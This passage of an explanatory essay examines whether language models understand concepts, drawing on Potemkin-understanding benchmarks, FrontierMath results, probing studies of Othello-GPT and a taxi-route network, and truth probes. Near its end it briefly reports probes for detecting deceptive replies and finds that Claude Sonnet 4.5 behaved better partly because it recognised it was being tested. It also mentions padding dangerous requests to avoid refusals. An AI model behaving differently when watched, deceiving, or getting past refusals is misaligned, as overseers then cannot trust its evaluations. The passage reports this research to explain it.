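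The main example is a rhyme scheme. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB poem the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to write text in that scheme, it supplied words that did not rhyme. When asked whether the words rhymed, it correctly said no. A person might not know what ABAB means, or might be unable to think of a rhyme, but it would be very odd for them to explain the scheme, break it and then immediately spot the mistake.

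To find out how common this is, they chose 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological bias, including analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. They used definitions as keystones, and the seven models they tested defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, by classifying examples, generating new ones under constraints, or editing a passage so that it did or did not fit the concept. Economics students supplied the game-theory examples to classify, and behavioural scientists labelled posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

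The table gives the potemkin rate, which is the share of wrong answers on concepts that the model had defined correctly. Guessing gets half the classification answers right, so the error rate for that task is doubled to make 1 mean no better than chance.

| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
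| Gemini-2.0 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A model might make such mistakes because its idea of the concept is consistent but mistaken, or because that idea is inconsistent. To distinguish these causes, Mancoridis and colleagues had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a new conversation whether the item was an example. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is chance, scores ranged from 0.03 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o, and the overall score was 0.22.

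They also devised an automatic test that needs no experts. When a model answered a standard exam question correctly, they had it write five related questions, answer them and grade its answers. They also had it grade answers that they had asked it to make slightly wrong. Whenever a grade was not the expected one, the model must have made a mistake in either answering or grading. On the same scale, the overall rate was 0.62, which they call a lower bound because a model may also approve its own wrong answers.

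### How strong is the Potemkin result?

The published rates look worse than the raw errors. The classification rate of 0.55 is double the raw error rate, so the models got about 28% of the answers wrong. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, gives overall rates of 0.28, 0.20 and 0.20 for the three tasks. The last two are also half the published figures, although the published table mentions doubling only for classification.

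The same post criticises the lack of a human baseline, while conceding that people would probably not fail 20–30% of the time. The gap is serious because the whole argument depends on a claim about people. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make. This reply is convincing for rhymes but less so for the Reddit posts, since many students who can define the sunk cost fallacy would still disagree with a behavioural scientist about whether a stranger's complaint involves it.

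A correct definition may also be weak evidence of understanding. Teachers don't assume that a pupil who can recite the quadratic formula can use it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore ran a simulation in which models also had to classify some examples correctly to pass, and found that this improved later performance only modestly. But they judged later performance on ten further questions, apparently allowing no mistakes. Someone who gets 95% of such questions right will get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

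A more basic difficulty is that the definition leaves no room for slips. It takes every answer to show how the model interprets the concept, so a single wrong answer after a correct definition counts as potemkin understanding. By that standard, people also have it when they make mistakes because they are tired or in a hurry. One of the examples from the automatic test looks like a slip. Claude correctly worked out that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but it rejected this answer when grading it. The error shows that the model is unreliable about cousins, but not that it has an alien concept of them.

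The two automatic measures also differ on which models are worst. Claude-3.5 and GPT-4o were by far the least consistent about their own examples, but in the test with related questions Claude had the lowest rate and GPT-4o the third lowest. If both measured how coherent a model's concepts are, we would expect similar rankings.

The particular rates are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may do much better. But the argument about exams still holds. A test designed for people relies on facts about how people go wrong, and we can't assume that models go wrong in the same ways.

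*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) examines a related gap, between what models can say about other people's minds and how well they use it. One of the tests, SimpleToM, uses stories such as one in which a shopper picks up a can of crisps without knowing that they are mouldy. One model, a version of Llama, recognised what the characters knew 99.4% of the time but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions about what they would do or whether it was reasonable. The gap ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points on SimpleToM but was under 9 points on another test, and on a third test, one model did better at the applied questions. Changing how the models answered closed part of the gap. This variation suggests that the gap depends heavily on the task and is not a general inability to apply what a model can state.

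A model's success at a task can also differ from its ability to explain its choices. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had a model choose settings for a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, and explain its choices. Its choices worked more often than its explanations were right, by 31 percentage points. When it chose settings for training a neural network, where it could see more of what was happening, its explanations were right more often than its choices worked, by 30 points. An examiner who tested only explanations would have ranked the model's abilities in the wrong order. Chacón Sartori notes that the pattern may not extend beyond these two tasks.

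### When the hardest questions run out

Another approach is to set problems so hard that shortcuts seem impossible. FrontierMath, which the research organisation Epoch AI runs, consists of unpublished problems by professional mathematicians, with answers that a computer can check. Its hardest level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems that can take a specialist weeks. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems.

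In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). It then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish between the best models. The model was tested on a corrected set of 43 problems that Epoch had released in June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) explains that the update dealt with errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems across all tiers. A correct answer can be marked wrong if the answer key is wrong, so some earlier failures may have been due more to errors in the test than to the models' limitations.

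Contamination is less likely here than with a public exam, but still possible. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has had access to many of the problems and solutions, though Epoch has said the company agreed not to train on them. Shortcuts are also possible because a computer checks only the final answer, so a model might find the right number by spotting a pattern it could not prove.

Later results are harder to explain in these ways. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it has not made public (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The model cannot have copied the proof of a new theorem from an answer key, and a lucky guess would not pass a check of every step. OpenAI warns that results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and mathematicians will need time to judge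 how much of the work is new and important.

These achievements undermine the old argument that machines lack understanding because they can't do difficult mathematics. Someone who relied on that argument in 2025 can hardly say now that the difficulty never mattered, unless she already had another reason to deny that machines understand. Searle had one, since he assumed from the start that the answers from his Chinese room would be perfect.

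Success on hard problems is also weak evidence that a model can solve easy ones. People find research mathematics harder than rhyming, so we expect someone who can do the mathematics to be able to rhyme. That inference depends on how human abilities go together, and the Potemkin study warns against assuming that a model's abilities follow the same pattern. A model that scores well on the hardest problems available therefore still needs to be tested on easy ones.

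A test that relies on difficulty also soon stops being useful, because it separates models only while some of them fail. ARC-AGI-3 relies on unfamiliar games instead, and its scores have risen nearly as fast. Tests that compare two versions of a question stay useful for longer. If a model gets both Winograd sentences right and changes its answer when the names swap places, this rules out a particular explanation of its success, even if every other model can do it too.

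## Tests of internal organisation

A pair of well-chosen questions can rule out one explanation of a model's success but usually leaves several others. Researchers can narrow these down by looking inside the model. They first need to decide what evidence would show that the model represents something, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.

### Harding's three criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023) proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if the pattern carries information about the property, the network uses that information in its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. She turns each of these three criteria into an experiment.

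The test for information is to train a probe to predict a property of the input from the activations. Suppose half of the sentences have singular subjects and half have plural ones, so the uncertainty about number is 1 bit. The probe's penalty on each sentence is −log₂ of the probability it gives the correct label. On average, this penalty can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains given the activations, so subtracting the average penalty from 1 bit gives a minimum for the information they carry. If the probe always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, its penalty is about 0.15 bits, and the activations carry at least 0.85 bits about number.

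To test whether a model uses certain information, researchers remove it and check whether the output gets worse in the expected way. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model might put 99% of its probability on "are" and 1% on "is". If researchers alter the activations until probes can no longer distinguish singular from plural, the two verbs should become about equally likely. If the model switched to 99% "were" and 1% "was", the researchers would have disturbed its information about tense, not number.

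The alteration should also leave other properties unchanged, which researchers can check with probes for those properties. Harding points out that erasing a single direction may not meet this requirement, because the direction can also carry other information, such as which words are nouns. The erasure may also be incomplete, since a more complex probe can sometimes recover the erased property.

The third experiment starts from the model's mistakes. Suppose the model writes "The keys to the cabinet is", and the probe classifies the subject as singular. Researchers shift the activations until the probe classifies it as plural, again without changing other properties. If the model then writes "are", the incorrect singular value caused the error.

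Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) had done something similar in *Under the Hood* with an older kind of network that reads one word at a time. Their probes showed where in a sentence the information about grammatical number became corrupted when the network chose the wrong verb. Adjusting the network's activations using the correct number made it much more accurate on difficult sentences. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) matches experiments of this kind to Harding's criteria and counts them as preliminary evidence that language models represent grammatical features.

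### What makes a value wrong?

The third experiment depends on researchers knowing the correct value. They label "the keys to the cabinet" plural because they take the activations to represent the number of the subject. Suppose the activations instead represent the number of the most recent noun. Then the singular reading was correct, because "cabinet" is singular, and the mistake was choosing a verb to match that noun. Changing the reading to plural would repair the verb in either case, so researchers can't tell from the repair which description is right.

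Testing more sentences would help. If the activations follow the subject's number in nearly every sentence and the nearest noun's only in a few long ones, they most naturally count as representing the subject's number and occasionally misrepresenting it. But the same results also fit the interpretation that they represent, without error, "the subject's number in easy sentences and the nearest noun's in hard ones". This is the disjunction problem that arose for the frog's cell.

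To rule out the second description, we need to know what the activations are supposed to do. We could get this from a theory based on learned functions, on which training kept the activations because tracking the subject led to the right verbs. Harding's experiments don't provide such a theory. She only specifies the task on which the network's outputs count as better or worse, and accepts that her criteria don't settle exactly what a state represents.

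*Representation in large language models* (2025) uses nearly the same information condition but leaves out misrepresentation. It argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own, so a test for representation doesn't need to include errors. But a theory of content still has to specify when a representation is wrong, even though someone with a wrong map may arrive by luck and someone with a good map may ignore it. The correction experiment is also useful for finding out why a model failed.

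When Anthropic researchers forced Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described its own physical form as the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the feature helps cause what the model writes. But forcing a feature so far beyond its usual range doesn't show how the model uses it in an ordinary conversation. They also call the description a misapplication of the feature, which again requires an account of what the feature is for.

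### A board inside Othello-GPT

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues looked for a more complicated representation than grammatical number, which has only two values, in a small transformer called Othello-GPT. Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of one or more of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs are then turned over to the player's colour. The network learned to predict legal next moves from lists of moves alone, such as "F5, D6, C3", without being given the rules or any description of the board.

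Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the model's activations whether each square on the board was empty, black or white. Their best probes, which were small neural networks, were wrong about 1.7% of the time, while linear probes were wrong about 20% of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein use the experiment to show how probing fits theories that explain representation in terms of information.

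Li's group then changed the activations so that the probe's output for one square changed, for example from black to white. The network's predictions shifted to the moves that would be legal on the altered board. This happened even for arrangements of discs that no legal game could produce, so the predictions could not have come from a memorised game with that position.

Later in 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the network encoded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, which changes every turn even when the disc's colour doesn't. Linear probes trained to detect this worked very well. Li's linear probes had failed because the researchers had chosen categories that the network did not use, so a failed probe is weak evidence that information is missing.

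In 2024 a group that included Adam Karvonen examined how the network works out the state of the board and found many local rules, each covering a few squares. One rule might be, roughly, that if a player has just moved to a certain square and particular neighbouring squares are occupied, then a certain disc has changed colour. The network apparently had no single compact procedure for turning over discs across the whole board.

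This weakens the claim that Othello-GPT discovered the rules of the game in the form a person would state them. It doesn't undermine the evidence that the network represents the board, because the network could be using the local rules to update that representation. On Beckmann and Queloz's tiers, it seems to have a good grasp of the state of the game but a much weaker grasp of its principles.

### The taxi that lost its place

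In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained similar networks on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride listed a starting point, a destination and a series of turns, such as "N NW NE E", and the network had to predict the next turn. The most accurate network, which learned from random walks, chose legal turns 99% of the time. But when Vafa's team drew the map that its routes implied, some streets ran in impossible directions or jumped over others. The network also did much worse when they forced the taxi off course. They concluded that it was "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

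Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, point out that such errors have two possible causes. A tourist may turn where there is no street because her map is wrong, or because her map is good but she is wrong about which corner she is on.

The researchers looked for the map in the network trained on random walks. For each of about 4,500 intersections, they averaged the activations from every time the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average to get a direction in activation space for that intersection. They then used these directions to read the taxi's position on new rides. The readings were right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

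They then "teleported" the taxi when it was one move from its destination, by subtracting the direction for its actual intersection and adding the direction for another one, from which the destination required a different turn. In 200 sampled cases, the network chose the correct turn for the new position 93% of the time. It never chose that turn without the change, and chose it only 8% of the time when they used random intersections.

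A street map also has to record which intersections connect. Beckmann and colleagues put an intersection's direction into the activations, gave the network a move, and checked which other intersection's direction grew most. The correct intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and among the top five for 93.3%. The network also tracked which way the destination lay. Without this information, the taxi still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

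The network went wrong because it sometimes lost its place on the map. It packs thousands of intersections into relatively few dimensions, so their directions overlap. The closest neighbour of an intersection's direction is, on average, at an angle of 48 degrees to it. A signal of strength s for the true intersection therefore also gives that neighbour a reading of

s × cos 48° ≈ 0.67s

At a strength of 300, the true intersection leads by about 100. At 150 it leads by only about 50, so less noise can make the wrong intersection win. The signal became particularly weak late in long rides when the destination was still far away, which was rare in training. The training rides started about nine moves from their destinations, while the typical distance in one of the tests was 32.

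Most slips of this kind did no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, the share of test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. This result fits Harding's third criterion well. The share of forced detours that the taxi completed also rose, from 63.1% to 71.9%, but the taxi still failed more than a quarter of them.

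The reanalysis also doesn't rescue the networks trained on more direct routes, as the table shows. (The network trained on shortest routes was smaller than the other two.)

| Training rides | Intersections reliably readable | Streets recovered by a probe | Test rides with no illegal turn | Forced detours completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest routes with some noise | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
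| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% |

Vafa's detour test therefore distinguished the network with a good map from the two with little evidence of one, but it could not show why the best network still made mistakes.

### Tracing a diagnosis

Unlike Othello-GPT and the taxi network, which each did one task, Claude 3.5 Haiku is a general model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers studied how it answered a medical question, a case Queloz and Beckmann use to illustrate sound circuitry. The prompt described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. It asked which one other symptom to check for. The model's most likely answer was "visual disturbances", followed by too much protein in the urine.

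Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned. The model might have identified the condition and inferred its other effects, or it might have gone straight from the words in the prompt to words that often appear near them in medical texts.

To find out which, the researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features activated which others on the way to the answer. They built it in several steps:

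1. Single neurons usually respond to many unrelated things, so they trained a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the model's computation with units that are easier to interpret. Only a few of these are active at a time, and each tends to stand for one thing.
2. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to each later feature and to the answer.
3. This produced millions of links, so they kept only those that mattered most.
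4. They grouped features with similar roles under labels such as "preeclampsia".

In the graph, the patient's symptoms activated the preeclampsia features, which in turn activated features for other signs of the disease. The symptoms also activated features for a rival diagnosis, a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's top answer changed to "decreased appetite", which fits the rival diagnosis. This is good evidence that the model reached its original answer through the diagnosis of preeclampsia.

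However, the graph covers a single prompt and describes a replacement for the model, with terms for whatever the replacement fails to capture. The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An intermediate step called "preeclampsia" also doesn't show what the model represents about the disease. The features might connect the names of its symptoms without representing how it damages the liver or raises blood pressure. A doctor would need to vary the case in several ways, as with the questions about the Moon, to find out whether the model tracks those causal links.

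### Does a model believe what it represents?

A model can represent preeclampsia without believing that a patient has it, just as a doctor can consider a diagnosis and reject it. Researchers looking for beliefs therefore need to find an internal state in the model that distinguishes what it takes to be true from what it merely considers.

Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein proposed four conditions in 2025 for treating such a state as a belief:

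- **Accuracy.** The state is mostly right about subjects on which we would expect the model to be well informed.
- **Coherence.** It respects logic, so it does not mark both a claim and its negation as true.
- **Uniformity.** It works in the same way for different subjects, such as chemistry and geography.
- **Use.** The model relies on it in producing its output.

The conditions were partly a response to problems with earlier "truth probes". In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier on a model's activations for true and false statements, and it judged new statements fairly well. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested such probes on negated sentences. Probes trained on sentences such as "Paris is in France" often did no better than chance on sentences such as "Paris is not in France", and sometimes did worse. A state that marked both sentences as true would fail the coherence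 condition.

They found similar problems with a method by Collin Burns and colleagues, which needs no labels. It looks for a direction that assigns a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. A direction that tracks truth meets this requirement, but so does one that tracks what most people would say. The method might find either, and the two give different answers where most people are mistaken.

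Lennart Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation of the trouble with negation in 2024. They found that truth affects activations along two directions, g and q. Roughly,

a = m + τg + τpq

where m is an average for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. In ordinary sentences, truth moves the activations along g + q, so a probe trained only on these learns that direction. In negated sentences, truth moves them along g − q. Relative to the average, the probe's reading for a true negated sentence is then

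(g + q) · (g − q) = |g|² − |q|²

This is negative if q is longer than g. The probe would then classify true negated sentences as false and false ones as true, which explains how it could do worse than chance.

They fixed this by training on both affirmative and negated sentences and separating out the direction that keeps its meaning under negation. The new probe distinguished true statements from false ones with about 94% accuracy. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes to detect deception in Llama-3.3-70B. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught at least 95% of deceptive replies, though the researchers did not consider it robust enough to serve as a defence.

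These results make it harder to argue that truth probes pick up only superficial features of sentences. But accuracy is just one of the four conditions. To test use, researchers would need to change the supposed belief and see whether the model's answers and actions change together, including its answers to questions that depend on the belief indirectly. A model needn't meet all the conditions perfectly, since people hold inconsistent beliefs too. But calling the state a belief becomes less useful as the state becomes less coherent and less widely used.

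### A correct circuit that loses the vote

The taxi network had a good map and still made wrong turns, so a wrong answer doesn't show that a model lacks the circuitry for the right one. Queloz and Beckmann discuss several ways in which good circuitry can fail to affect the output.

Some of a model's circuitry may stay inactive on some inputs. Llama-3, for example, does some arithmetic with rules that respond only to numbers within limited ranges. People can also keep circuitry inactive on purpose, by adding text to a dangerous request so that the model doesn't activate the features behind its refusals.

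It may also be active but misapplied, as in the taxi network, which used its map from the wrong position.

A third possibility is that other mechanisms outvote it. Geonhee Kim, Marco Valentino and André Freitas found a circuit in language models that judges syllogisms by their logical form. Consider this example:

- All apples are vegetations.
- All vegetations are institutions.
- Therefore, some apples are institutions.

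The conclusion follows from the premises (assuming that apples exist), although the second premise is absurd. The logical circuit makes the model more likely to accept the argument, but mechanisms that respond to the content of the sentences make it less likely to. The model is therefore less likely to accept this argument than a valid one about apples being edible fruits. People make the same kind of mistake when they reject a valid argument because they dislike its conclusion.

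Daking Rai and colleagues found similar competition in models that had to balance opening and closing brackets. Strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy on some tasks from about zero to nearly 100%. This intervention only increased the influence of existing mechanisms, so the models probably had the ability already.

Finally, the model may fail because it does a fixed amount of computation for each token, which may not be enough to solve a problem with many steps when it has to answer immediately. Letting the model write out intermediate steps gives it more computation and may fix the failure.

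A related experiment suggests that models can have useful abilities without applying them at the right time. Constantin Venhoff and colleagues (2026) found that a reasoning model's written steps fell into a few types, such as planning, checking and backtracking, and that the base model it was trained from could already produce them. They added a simple classifier to choose the next type of step and nudged the base model's activations towards that type, which closed most of the performance gap between the two models. However, the classifier's choices contributed to this improvement, and the base model alone still couldn't solve the problems as well.

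As with failures on tests of behaviour, anyone who claims that a model has hidden competence should remove the obstacle and show that its performance recovers.

### Two fallacies about mechanisms

Finding a circuit can also mislead researchers. If they find a good circuit for addition but the model does not use it for some sums, they may infer that the model answers those sums without understanding. Queloz and Beckmann call this inference the localisation fallacy, because it assumes that the ability is located in only one part of the network.

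Neural networks often have backup components. GPT-2 completes "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", using attention heads that copy the name. If researchers disable one of these heads, others in later layers take over. In a 2026 study of GPT-2, Xi Chen and colleagues searched for a circuit, a small set of connections that could do a task alone, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections. Twenty searches produced several circuits with little overlap.

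This shows that no single one of these circuits is necessary, but not that the model normally uses them all. The circuits were tested with the rest of the network masked, and a circuit that works under those conditions may contribute little when the whole network is active.

The heuristic exclusion fallacy is the inference that a model doesn't understand a task because it relies partly on a crude method. When Claude added 36 and 59, one pathway only estimated the sum, but Claude combined that estimate with an exact last digit to get the right answer. Estimating alone would be a reason to doubt that Claude could add. Researchers therefore have to assess the whole combination before they dismiss one part as a shortcut.

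The film-review classifier shows the limits of the warning. It also combined a crude cue, the actor's name, with other information from the review, but the cue made its answers worse whenever the name and the review disagreed. Whether a heuristic is part of a sound method depends on how well the whole method performs when the heuristic is wrong.

### How far this reaches the largest models

These detailed results come from small networks or from models several generations old. The most capable current models might work differently. They have more room to memorise, and nobody can reverse-engineer one in full.

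Queloz and Beckmann reply that larger models tend, if anything, to generalise better. This may be because general solutions make up a larger share of the possible weight settings in a bigger network, so training is more likely to find one. A larger network also has room to learn procedures for rare tasks that a smaller one would not learn. Queloz and Beckmann treat the findings from small models as proofs of what is possible. The findings are a fair answer to the claim that a transformer could never contain a map or a general method of addition, but they don't establish that a particular frontier model has a sound method for diagnosing a particular disease.

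They also argue that trusting one kind of answer doesn't require a complete account of the model. Researchers could check that kind of answer alone against the proposed conditions for understanding, such as whether sound circuitry controls the output. People without access to the activations can get some indirect evidence from behavioural tests.

Companies already apply some internal tests to their largest models and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new release. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, Anthropic looked for features related to the model recognising that it was being tested. Suppressing some of these features made the model misbehave more often, which suggests that its good behaviour in tests depended partly on that recognition. This is useful evidence about one cause of the model's behaviour, but the method is much closer to steering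 a single feature than to fully tracing a procedure.

A doctor who uses a closed model can't run such interventions herself. She depends on the company to investigate her kind of case and to publish what it finds, including the failures. She also needs new evidence after each major update, because further training changes the weights and may alter which mechanisms control the answer.
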